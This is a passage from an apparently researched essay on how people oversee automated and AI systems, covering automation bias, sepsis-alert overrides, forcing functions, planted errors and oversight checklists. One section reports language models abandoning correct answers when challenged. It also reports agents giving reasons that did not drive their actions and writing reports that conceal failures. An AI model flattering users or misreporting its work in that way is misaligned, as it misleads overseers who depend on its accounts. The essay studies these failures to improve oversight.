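A later X-ray experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors only correct advice. They rated advice labeled as AI higher than advice labeled as human, and they were most accurate when AI advice came with marks on the image. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the doctors would have resisted errors. It does suggest that the radiologists' low opinion of AI advice in the earlier study was not a fixed trait of the profession.

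### When people prefer the algorithm

People outside medicine sometimes follow an algorithm more readily than they follow other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. The measure was *weight on advice*, which is how far someone moves toward the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

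In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound off the true weight. Some were told, accurately, that the advice came from those participants, and others, also accurately, that an algorithm had calculated it from their guesses. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds and moved toward the advice by their group's average proportion would have revised their guess to 177 if told it came from people and 174 if told it came from an algorithm.

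| What people estimated | Weight on advice from people | Weight on the same advice from an algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Whether two people would be attracted | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight, with advice from one other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The result of the attraction experiment surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict it, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice by about 14 percentage points.

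This extra reliance was mostly a good thing. Averaging one's own guess with one other person's would give the other guess a weight of 0.5. Advice that pools hundreds of guesses deserves more, so people gave even the algorithm too little weight. They also had no evidence against the advice, so the experiments show that people trust an algorithm to some degree, not that they fail to challenge it when it is visibly wrong.

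People's preference for the algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The choice of human adviser can explain why these results differ from Gaube's. The algorithm had an advantage when Logg's participants compared it with strangers from an earlier study, but not when Gaube's doctors compared one with an experienced radiologist. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed data that other researchers had used to argue that people always prefer a human doctor. They found that patients preferred the doctor when the two had equally good records, but preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. In all three studies, people seem to respond to how much they think the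 adviser knows.

Experiments on government decisions also found no special deference to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three samples, which had 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. In the second sample, people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*.

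Selective adherence matters for oversight because a person can challenge a system often without checking whether it is right. A caseworker who queries only the predictions that surprise her will let through the errors that agree with her prejudices. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm had led to discrimination, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them wary.

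### What happens after a mistake

Trust in machines may break down differently from trust in people. In their research review *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), Madhavan and Wiegmann argue that people treat machines in many of the ways they treat other people, but expect machines to be close to perfect. People therefore see a colleague's error as unfortunate but normal, and a machine's error as a sign that the machine doesn't work.

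Dietvorst's experiments on algorithm aversion fit this account. As Logg and colleagues point out, people who had *not* seen the statistical model perform chose it more often than their own forecasts, and those who had seen it make mistakes were more tolerant of mistakes by a human forecaster.

A junior pilot who catches a captain in one error doesn't usually conclude that the captain can't fly. If people do draw that kind of conclusion about machines, a procedure for challenging machines has to do two things that training in how to speak up to a captain wasn't designed to do: get people to question a system that has never visibly failed, and keep them from abandoning a useful system after its first failure.

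In an experiment reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led 26 people to a meeting room. It performed badly on the way for half of them. A fire alarm then went off, artificial smoke filled the hallway, and the robot pointed toward an exit they had never used. All 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in.

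Half of these people had seen the robot fail and still followed it, which is surprising if one visible failure destroys trust in a machine. An emergency may leave no time to think about past errors. Perhaps they thought the robot was part of the building's safety equipment, put there by somebody responsible. They may also have guessed that the researchers wouldn't let them get hurt. The last two explanations involve trust in the people responsible for the robot, and machines at work nearly always have people responsible for them too.

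### The employer behind the machine

The strongest support for the second premise comes from workplaces. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026, The BMJ) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient has come to harm and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

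The doctor in this example has looked at the evidence and disagrees with the machine. Like a first officer who can see that the approach is too fast, she hesitates because objecting may have bad consequences for her. But the consequences the two face differ in size and timing, as some invented figures show.

Let *p* be her probability that the lump is harmless. Suppose that, counting everybody's costs, an unnecessary biopsy costs 1,000 and a delayed cancer diagnosis costs 19,000. Overriding the tool is the better choice when

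1,000*p* > 19,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 95%.

Now count only what reaches the doctor. Suppose that she feels an unnecessary biopsy as a loss of 100, the paperwork for an override costs her 50, and an override that proves wrong costs her 9,900. She overrides when

100*p* > 50 + 9,900(1 − *p*), or *p* > 99.5%.

A doctor who is 98% sure that the lump is harmless should override the tool, but she'll order the biopsy. Without the paperwork, she would still need to be 99% sure to override the tool, so she would still order it. Nearly all the pressure to follow the tool comes from what happens to her if she overrides it and is wrong. Removing those consequences but keeping the paperwork would lower her threshold to 50%, and if she thought only of herself, she would then override the tool far too readily. Legal protection for overseers, which a later section covers, therefore has to be partial to work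 well.

A junior who challenges a captain mostly risks the captain's displeasure, which a shared script can soften. Nothing the doctor says to the thyroid software would change her situation. Only the managers who designed the form and whoever would judge her afterwards could change it.

*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes similar pressure on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. The hospital's software issued a sepsis alert for a man in her care. Beebe felt certain that this was a false alarm and that the software had failed to allow for his leukemia. She understood that the rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a risk of infection,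 and the test found no sepsis.

The hospital disputes her account of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocol is recommended but not compulsory, that nurses should use their judgment and call the doctor, and that it would discipline a nurse for an override only if she had blatantly breached standards of care. Both accounts could be sincere. A right to override has little value if nurses believe they need permission to use it.

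The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the system, 31% said they couldn't, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Unions have campaigned against these tools, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer, so the 24% could be too high. The answers about permission are probably more reliable, and they suggest that many hospitals have given their software a kind of authority over nurses.

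Colleagues can also make an objection unpleasant. Beebe is a union representative as well as a nurse, and when her hospital introduced a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs, she asked how it would work on different bodies and how fast nurses had to respond to its alerts. She told Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that managers treated nurses with questions as people who resisted technology. The sensor could not take offense, but the people who had chosen it could. (The hospital dropped it after about a year, because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.)

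In another case in the same article, the order to act on an automated alert came from a person. Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of a Nevada hospital when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys couldn't clear the fluid, so it might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the order. Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

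The analogy fits this case almost perfectly, because Hart was a junior objecting to a senior and could have used the CUS script word for word. But the alert changed the disagreement, because the charge nurse was relying on a system and a protocol as well as her own judgment, and she couldn't say what about the patient had triggered the alert. Hart needed someone with the authority to set the protocol aside, and he got one by luck.

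### Alerts that people ignore

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when it recognized a cardiac arrest. It recognized more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. In a randomized trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers who worked alone, apparently because they largely ignored the alerts.

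Nobody has studied why. Hildt suggests a lack of trust, poor training, alerts that came without an explanation, and false alarms that could send ambulances to the wrong people. The rules of the trial may matter too. The dispatchers could ignore an alert, whereas Beebe thought she had to follow one. This contrast shows little by itself, because the jobs, the software and the countries were all different. But we would expect it if staff defer to the institution that adopts a machine at least as much as to the machine.

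A hospital could test whether having to justify an override makes nurses follow more wrong alerts. It would give two groups of nurses the same alerts, some of them wrong. One group could dismiss an alert with a single click, and the other would have to write a justification. If the second group followed more of the wrong alerts, the written justification would be the cause, since both groups would be using the same software.

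Social pressure can also favor ignoring the machine. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* notes that doctors may worry about looking less competent if they rely on a computer for a diagnosis. Early research found that people judged such doctors more harshly, although more recent work found that people appreciate professionals who use these aids. A doctor with this worry may need help to consider the software's advice, not to object to it.

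### Which procedures carry over

The second premise is roughly true of Beebe and the thyroid doctor, who had an objection and a reason to fear the consequences, but it is false of Skitka's students, who had the evidence on their screens and nobody to fear. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint article in The Lancet, Abulibdeh (2026) blames time pressure and institutional constraints as well as automation bias for turning oversight into cursory approval, and these causes need different remedies.

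Procedures from aviation and medicine should also work for people in Beebe's position if they are used to challenge other people about the machine. She needed a quick way to reach someone who could waive the protocol, and a rule that an objection made in good faith would not count against her. Hospitals already know how to arrange both, at least as well as they know how to set up a challenge to a surgeon.

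People who have no objection are harder to help, and Skitka's experiment with 144 students tested several ways to help them. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also had to check every instruction, and learned about the two errors people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

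On average, the first group obeyed 3.84 of six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did clearly better than the first. The word "Verify" made no difference. None of the measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

Permission and duty, the core of what juniors receive in a cockpit, thus achieved little here. Learning how people go wrong helped more, and cut the number of wrong instructions students obeyed by about a third. But it didn't help when the aid was silent, because nothing then reminded them to look. The participants were also students in a single session, and the effect may not last through a year of night shifts.

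Having a partner didn't help either. A companion study at NASA also found automation bias among professional pilots, but every crew had two people, so it couldn't show whether a second pilot makes a difference. A second pilot might not help, because if both pilots can see the aid, it misleads both of them. A copilot who does notice the error has to contradict a colleague as well as a computer, which brings back the authority gradient.

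Another measure is to make people answerable for their mistakes. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots whom the researchers had made accountable did not perform significantly better with automation than the others. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had never been there, so people may sincerely but wrongly tell a supervisor that they checked.

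How much checking is worthwhile depends on how good the machine is. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that AI systems alone can now outperform people who have access to them on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such studies don't capture the breadth of clinical work. A doctor who disagrees with such a system will usually be wrong. Like the first officer with the better captain, she would be unwise to override it on a slight doubt, but the system's superiority is a poor reason to skip a quick recheck.

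### When the machine agrees too easily

Conversational AI should be the easiest kind of machine to challenge because it answers questions, gives reasons and never gets angry. A person can ask it "Are you sure?" as she would ask a colleague, but it may answer with what she wants to hear.

A chatbot's manner encourages trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that its answer was accurate. They also cite evidence that over-agreeable models endorse what users say more often than human judges do, and that users prefer and trust these models more than less agreeable ones. In an analysis of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, some users gave favorable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality, so user satisfaction is not a reliable way to find such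 cases.

Besides endorsing users' opinions, language models have withdrawn correct answers when questioned. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models a range of classification tasks and then questioned their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell. Those models are now several generations old, so the rate for current ones could be very different. The experiment still shows why a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

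How weak it is depends on how often the model backs down when it is *right*. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and an overseer challenges every answer. The figures in this table are invented.

| Who or what answers the challenge | Wrong answers withdrawn (of 50) | Right answers withdrawn (of 950) | Chance that a withdrawn answer was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program that repeats its calculation | 0 | 0 | None withdrawn |
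| A model that always gives way | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| A model that usually gives way | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| A colleague who checks the patient | 40 | 19 | 68% |

The overseer learns nothing by challenging either the program that always repeats itself or the model that always gives way, because the chance of an error stays at 5%. She learns a little by challenging the model that usually gives way. A withdrawal raises the chance of an error from 5% to 7%, and a refusal to withdraw lowers it to about 1.3%. If she accepts every withdrawal, she discards 570 right answers to remove 45 wrong ones.

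Graded assertiveness is a bad fit for an over-agreeable model. The sequence works on a captain because he resists. Each firmer statement gives him a reason to reconsider, and if he finally agrees, his agreement means something because he was reluctant to give it. An over-agreeable model may apologize and reverse itself at the first probe, and a firmer challenge would only make the overseer's opinion plainer and so easier to agree with. The two-challenge rule also fails, because the model will always produce an answer that *sounds* adequate.

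A user's relationship with a model resembles the inverted authority gradient in the Northwest cockpit, where a captain deferred to a first officer who had exaggerated his experience. The user outranks the model and can overrule it at any time, but she often believes it knows more than she does. If it also appears to accept her corrections, she may think she has supervised it.

AI agents make this harder because the overseer often judges an account of work she didn't see. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. They also warn that agents can give reasons that didn't drive their actions and write reports that conceal failures. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, it may confidently say it deleted the right one when asked, and it may apologize when accused whether or not anything went wrong, but the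 overseer could settle the question by looking in the folder.

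## Procedures that make overseers question a machine's output

An overseer can check an agent's report against the agent's files, but most people who watch a reliable machine don't doubt its output, so a procedure has to prompt them to question it. The procedure can require them to form their own view or direct them to evidence that doesn't come from the machine. Some of these procedures reduce the number of wrong outputs people accept, but they can also make people reject good advice.

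### Judging before the advice appears

Prison officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. The program gives its rating first, and the official clicks one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. That looks like automation bias, but it's hard to be sure because the officials never record what they would have decided alone.

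Recording a judgment first would settle this, and it would also give overseers something to compare a wrong rating with. The intensive-care doctors who stopped most of the unsafe doses had each named a dose beforehand. Agudo and colleagues tested this approach with 150 people in Spain, who read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half the participants gave their own rating before they saw the AI's, and half gave it afterwards.

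On the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. This comparison overstates the benefit of judging first, because only the second group had seen the AI's wrong advice. When the first group then saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it, 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the second group at the same step. That nine-point gap could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly −7 to 25).

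Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's rating. Another 32 gave the right one, and the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. This last group seems to have treated the AI as one more witness and settled on a rating in between. Asking people to go back to the statements might have helped more than having them judge first did.

In this experiment, correct AI ratings improved people's accuracy about as much as incorrect ones reduced it. The AI rated two cases correctly, and 63.2% of people who had seen its ratings got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not seen them yet. A procedure that only weakens the AI's influence will therefore make people less accurate if the AI is usually right.

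*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) also tested judging first, this time with a language model. It gave 70 doctors written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnosis first. The others wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then revised them. Doctors scored 75% without AI. Those who judged first finished at 82% and those who saw the AI first at 85%, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which a doctor would act on, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

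The trial provides little evidence about protection from bad advice, because it did not deliberately include any. GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than either group, so doctors who relied on it usually benefited.

Having doctors judge first may also have made the AI's analysis less independent. In 48% of the cases that Everett and colleagues sampled, the AI's own analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze the case before considering those answers, but this evidently wasn't enough. Software could avoid the problem by generating the AI's answer from the case alone and hiding it until the doctor has committed to hers, but the trial did not test this.

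The procedure added only about a minute to a case that took ten or eleven. Getting people to follow it may be harder. Of the 43 doctors who were supposed to judge first, six departed from the instructions on at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. The session lasted only an hour, and a researcher was on hand. On a night shift, more doctors would presumably type a token answer to see the machine's.

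### Making people think first

Recording a judgment is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people engage with a problem before they can go on. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three. One made people decide before seeing the advice and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third hid the advice until they clicked.

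The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each meal, had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants had no AI, some saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and some saw both only after one of the forcing designs. The table shows how accurately they identified the ingredient.

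| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice after forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 points people lost because of wrong advice, so they would still have done much better on those meals with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one designers should use.

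Forcing made almost no difference to the total score, which suggests that people did worse with it on the meals the AI got right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On the rest, the averages imply that people scored about 72% when they saw the advice at once and about 67% after forcing. If so, forcing raises scores by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers them by five when it is right, so the gains and losses balance when the AI is wrong about one time in five. With a more accurate AI, forcing would do more harm than good unless the mistakes it prevents are worse than the ones it adds. The five-point loss is an inference from rounded averages and may be noise, but it is worth testing properly because most systems in routine use are wrong far less often than one time in five.

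Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably remove the forcing designs. The experiment took participants about 15 minutes, but someone who clicks "see suggestion" 50 times a day may soon do it without thinking. A 30-second wait on each of 50 outputs would also take 25 minutes of a shift.

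Before starting a task, AI systems now often show a plan listing the steps they will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review such plans for writing tasks. One group first answered questions about what the plan assumed. A plan to summarize customer reviews, for instance, might assume that they all concern the current version of the product. A second group answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered neither.

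The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more demanding. Participants, however, thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Using both sets may have been useless or even harmful.

### Why explanations and confidence scores fall short

An explanation does not always lead people to question an AI's advice. In the meal experiment, people who saw an explanation with the advice were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, even though the explanation listed every ingredient the AI had recognized.

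The kind of mistake the AI made helps explain this. Suppose it overlooked the rice, the ingredient with the most carbohydrate on the plate. It would recommend replacing the ingredient with the second most, and show how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it would taste. All those figures could be right. The only sign of the mistake would be that rice was missing from the list, and a missing item is harder to notice than a wrong one.

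An explanation is more useful if it shows an input that the overseer can check. If the ward's program displays "154 kg" beside its rate, the nurse standing next to a man of about 70 kilograms has a good chance of catching the error. The message "based on this patient's weight and test results" would reassure her without giving her a figure to check.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness, because the machine calculates them from the same inputs. The program may report 99% confidence in its rate for a man of 154 kilograms even if that weight is wrong. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence when it was uncertain made no significant difference.

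Even when a system's confidence scores are accurate, checking only the doubtful outputs can miss many errors. Suppose a system accurately gives 900 outputs a score of 98% and 100 outputs a score of 80%. The confident outputs contain 18 errors and the doubtful ones 20. An overseer with time for only 100 checks should spend them on the doubtful outputs, but she will miss the other 18 errors, almost half of the total.

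Other kinds of explanation have not done much better. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid recommended maneuvers and was wrong on eight trials. People followed the wrong advice 60.6% of the time when the aid was transparent and 51.3% when it wasn't. The difference was not statistically significant. The experiment found no sign that transparency helped, though it can't rule out a small benefit.

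*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) examines explanations that compare the AI's choice with an alternative the person might have had in mind. People over-relied on the AI about as much with these as with ordinary explanations, even when they made their own decision first. The researchers think this may be because, whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative was even worse, so the comparison made the AI's choice look good.

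### Pausing when the evidence conflicts

In Skitka's experiment, putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference to the students. A pause that occurs only when the machine's output conflicts with other evidence should be harder to ignore, because it is rare and gives people something specific to check. Interruption alone probably makes little difference. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which interrupting people while they had wrong computer advice did not significantly change how often they made mistakes.

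In the earlier example, a rate far from yesterday's was wrong only about once in 23 times. If every such rate triggered a pause, a nurse who starts 50 infusions would stop about once. That is little extra work, but after 22 harmless pauses she may well dismiss the next one.

In their review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) note that frequent false alarms erode hospital staff's trust in automated warnings and slow their response. They suggest adjusting the alert threshold, grading alerts by urgency and suppressing those about a problem that staff are already treating. These measures should also suit a pause for questioning a machine's output, but the case for such a pause so far rests on reasoning and analogy. No trial has shown how many wrong outputs it would catch.

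### What a second reader adds

A second reader can either confirm the first reader's objections or look for errors the first reader missed, and these two arrangements have opposite effects. The following example applies the 83% catch rate and 29% false-rejection rate from the intensive-care simulation to 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and assumes that both readers perform at this level and make their mistakes independently.

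| Arrangement | Wrong outputs stopped (of 20) | Good outputs stopped (of 980) | Readings needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reader | 17 | 284 | 1,000 |
| A second reader must confirm each stop | 14 | 82 | 1,301 |
| Two readers see everything and either can stop it | 19 | 486 | 2,000 |

Hospitals and companies may prefer to call a second reader only when the first disagrees with the machine, because this is cheap and removes most of the false alarms. But the second reader never sees the errors that the first reader accepted, so this arrangement does nothing about automation bias. In this example, it lets three more wrong outputs through.

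It is also optimistic to assume that the two readers judge independently, as Skitka's pairs showed. Their judgments would be close to independent only if the second reader saw the case without the machine's answer or the first reader's verdict.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments that gave second opinions to people making decisions with an AI's advice. When the second opinion always appeared beside the AI's, people followed less of the AI's bad advice but also rejected more of its good advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. In some cases, letting people choose when to ask for a peer's opinion kept them from rejecting more good advice. But people who never doubt the AI have no reason to ask, so this option can't help them.

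### Planted errors

A supervisor can plant known errors among the machine's real outputs and record whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Planting known errors measures a reviewer's catch rate directly. Ordinary records can't do this, because nobody knows how many real errors the reviewer has missed. But a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches eight of ten, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If she catches 80 of 100, it is probably between 71% and 87%.

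Planted errors might also keep people alert by making errors less rare. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain real errors, and her supervisor adds 30 outputs with planted errors. She would then see an error about once in 20 outputs instead of once in 50. If that raised her catch rate from 60% to 80%, she would catch four more real errors but have 30 more outputs to review.

It is unknown whether planting errors in a machine's output makes users more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people used a language model to do a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. Researchers had supplied the model with plausible misinformation. Users who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task carefully, and they sometimes accepted misinformation despite hesitating. The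 researchers planted the errors to tell careful users from careless ones, and did not test whether the errors made anyone more careful.

The drawbacks are easier to foresee. The hospital needs a reliable way to remove every planted dose that a nurse approves before it reaches a pump. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like. A nurse who knows that the pharmacy always plants a dose ten times too high will catch every one, but may still miss a dose that is twice what it should be.

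### Holding overseers to account

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students using an automated aid made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. The pilots Mosier studied showed no significant improvement, perhaps because professionals already feel responsible.

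Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. *Check the box!* reports an experiment with AI-based personnel selection that measured how closely people examined the information about candidates. In one task, people told they were responsible clicked an average of 14.5 times in one detailed part of that information, while people warned about system errors clicked 22.1 times and people given neither message clicked 12.5 times. Each group had only about 30 people, who varied a great deal, so the figures are rough, but they agree with Skitka's finding that learning how people go wrong helps more than just having a duty to check.

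Accountability can also make people defer to the machine, as with the thyroid doctor who would have to answer for a mistaken override. To make a nurse careful, a hospital would have to review the wrong doses she approved as well as the overrides that turned out badly. It would also have to judge her by what she checked, not only by how the patient fared.

### Which procedures have been tested on current AI

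Most of these experiments used invented AI advice or older automation. Only two of these procedures, judging first and forcing questions, have been tested in controlled trials with generative AI, and the diagnostic trial used a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old.

| Procedure | What it has been tested with |
| --- | --- |
| Judging first | A customized GPT-4 and simulated AI advice |
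| Questions or delays before the output | AI-generated writing plans and simulated AI advice |
| Pausing on a conflict | By analogy only |
| A second opinion | AI recommendations in decision experiments |
| Planted errors | A language model, but only to measure reliance |
| Accountability | Cockpit-style automation and AI-based personnel selection |

Simulated advice works reasonably well for studying how people respond to a wrong answer. It is less useful for estimating how often a current system is wrong or how well an overseer could spot its mistakes, and the value of every procedure in the table depends on both.

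### Treating automation as a crew member

In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, NASA researchers Shively, Lachter and colleagues argue that airlines should extend crew training to automation that can suggest and monitor actions. They want pilots and automation to question each other and share information. For example, a pilot choosing where to divert with a sick passenger may have better information than the automation about the hospitals near each airport.

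The most practical part of the proposal is the *working agreement*, which sets in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route on its own until it detects a possible hazard, then have to ask the pilot before continuing. The agreement can also specify when the automation should warn the pilot, and how much better a new route must be before the automation interrupts to suggest it.

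On the ward, a working agreement might let the program change a rate by up to 10% without approval but require a nurse to confirm any larger change. That would let the nurse focus on the changes most likely to be dangerous. It would also set the program's limits before anyone is tired or in a hurry.

Shively and colleagues also describe a routine that pilots call "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot says what he is about to do, a colleague checks it, and both watch the result. If the automation announces the action and the pilot verifies it, the routine can easily become another prompt to approve. Monitoring the result helps because the pilot can see a turn, for example, on instruments that do not depend on the announcement.

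The paper reports no trial of the proposal. The proposal also assumes that people can learn to work with automation much as they do with one another, although fear won't keep automation from flagging a problem. Shively and colleagues acknowledge that getting the human to listen may be the harder part.

### The European checklist on human intervention

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In May 2026 it published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* to help those institutions assess how well people supervise their systems. The EDPS says the checklist is meant to help find gaps and is not a formal test of compliance.

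Most of the EDPS's items concern how an organization arranges its work, unlike the items on a pilot's checklist. Only some give a person anything to use while deciding a case.

| What an overseer can use during a case | What managers and auditors can use afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Override controls that are easy to reach | Records and analysis of every override |
| A plain-language reason for the decision | A sample of past decisions, such as 10% |
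| A second person who judges independently | Rates of agreement between reviewers |
| A set way to resolve disagreements | An analysis of causes after a failure |
| Authority to pause the system without reprisal | An independent audit |

Other measures affect the overseer before a case begins. They include training on automation bias, a maximum workload per shift, rotation between tasks, and periodic tests of how well people decide without the system. The EDPS also recommends planting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly people respond to them.

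These are sensible conditions for good oversight, but none of them directs the overseer to a particular piece of evidence. The list also includes confidence scores, which made no significant difference in the meal experiment, and override frequency as a measure of performance. A low override frequency could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it, so it is of little use without a catch rate.

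Auditing a random sample of decisions can miss rare errors. If reviewers let four wrong decisions through in every 1,000, a random 10% sample of those 1,000 has about a 66% chance of containing none of the four (0.9⁴). Auditors would need larger samples, or samples concentrated on risky cases, to notice the problem promptly.

The EDPS reports no test of the checklist. As with the surgical checklist, an institution could tick every box without changing what people do. A researcher could test the checklist by planting the same errors in several offices and comparing the share caught before and after the offices adopt its items.

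### A checklist for one dose

A bedside checklist for an AI recommendation could turn several of these procedures into actions for a nurse to take before starting the blood thinner at the program's rate. The example below has invented thresholds and has not been tested in a trial, so nobody should use it as clinical guidance.

| Item | Failure it should catch |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Write down the rate you expect before opening the recommendation. | Anchoring on the program's answer |
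| 2. Read the weight from the scale, with its unit, and compare it with the weight in the program. | A wrong input |
| 3. Name anything about this patient that the program may not know, such as new bleeding. | A patient the program's rule doesn't fit |
| 4. Compare the rate with the last confirmed rate and your own. If it differs by more than 20% from either, wait. | A sudden fault, or a conflict that nobody followed up |
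| 5. If any item raises a doubt, ask a pharmacist to calculate the rate without seeing the program's. | A recheck that repeats the same mistake |

Suppose the hospital gives 10 units per kilogram per hour. For the man who weighs 70 kilograms, the nurse writes down 700 units per hour. The program recommends 1,540. At item 2, she reads 70 kilograms on the scale and finds 154 in the program, so she can see that the program is using his weight in pounds. The pharmacist calculates the dose from the scale weight and also gets 700.

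Now suppose the program has the right weight and recommends 700, but the man has started to bleed. The recommendation is consistent with her own figure and yesterday's rate, so only item 3 can stop this dose. Adam Hart's objection to the fluids in Nevada was of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar dispute over the standard fluid dose for septic shock, 30 milliliters per kilogram, which critics consider unsafe for some patients whatever their weight.

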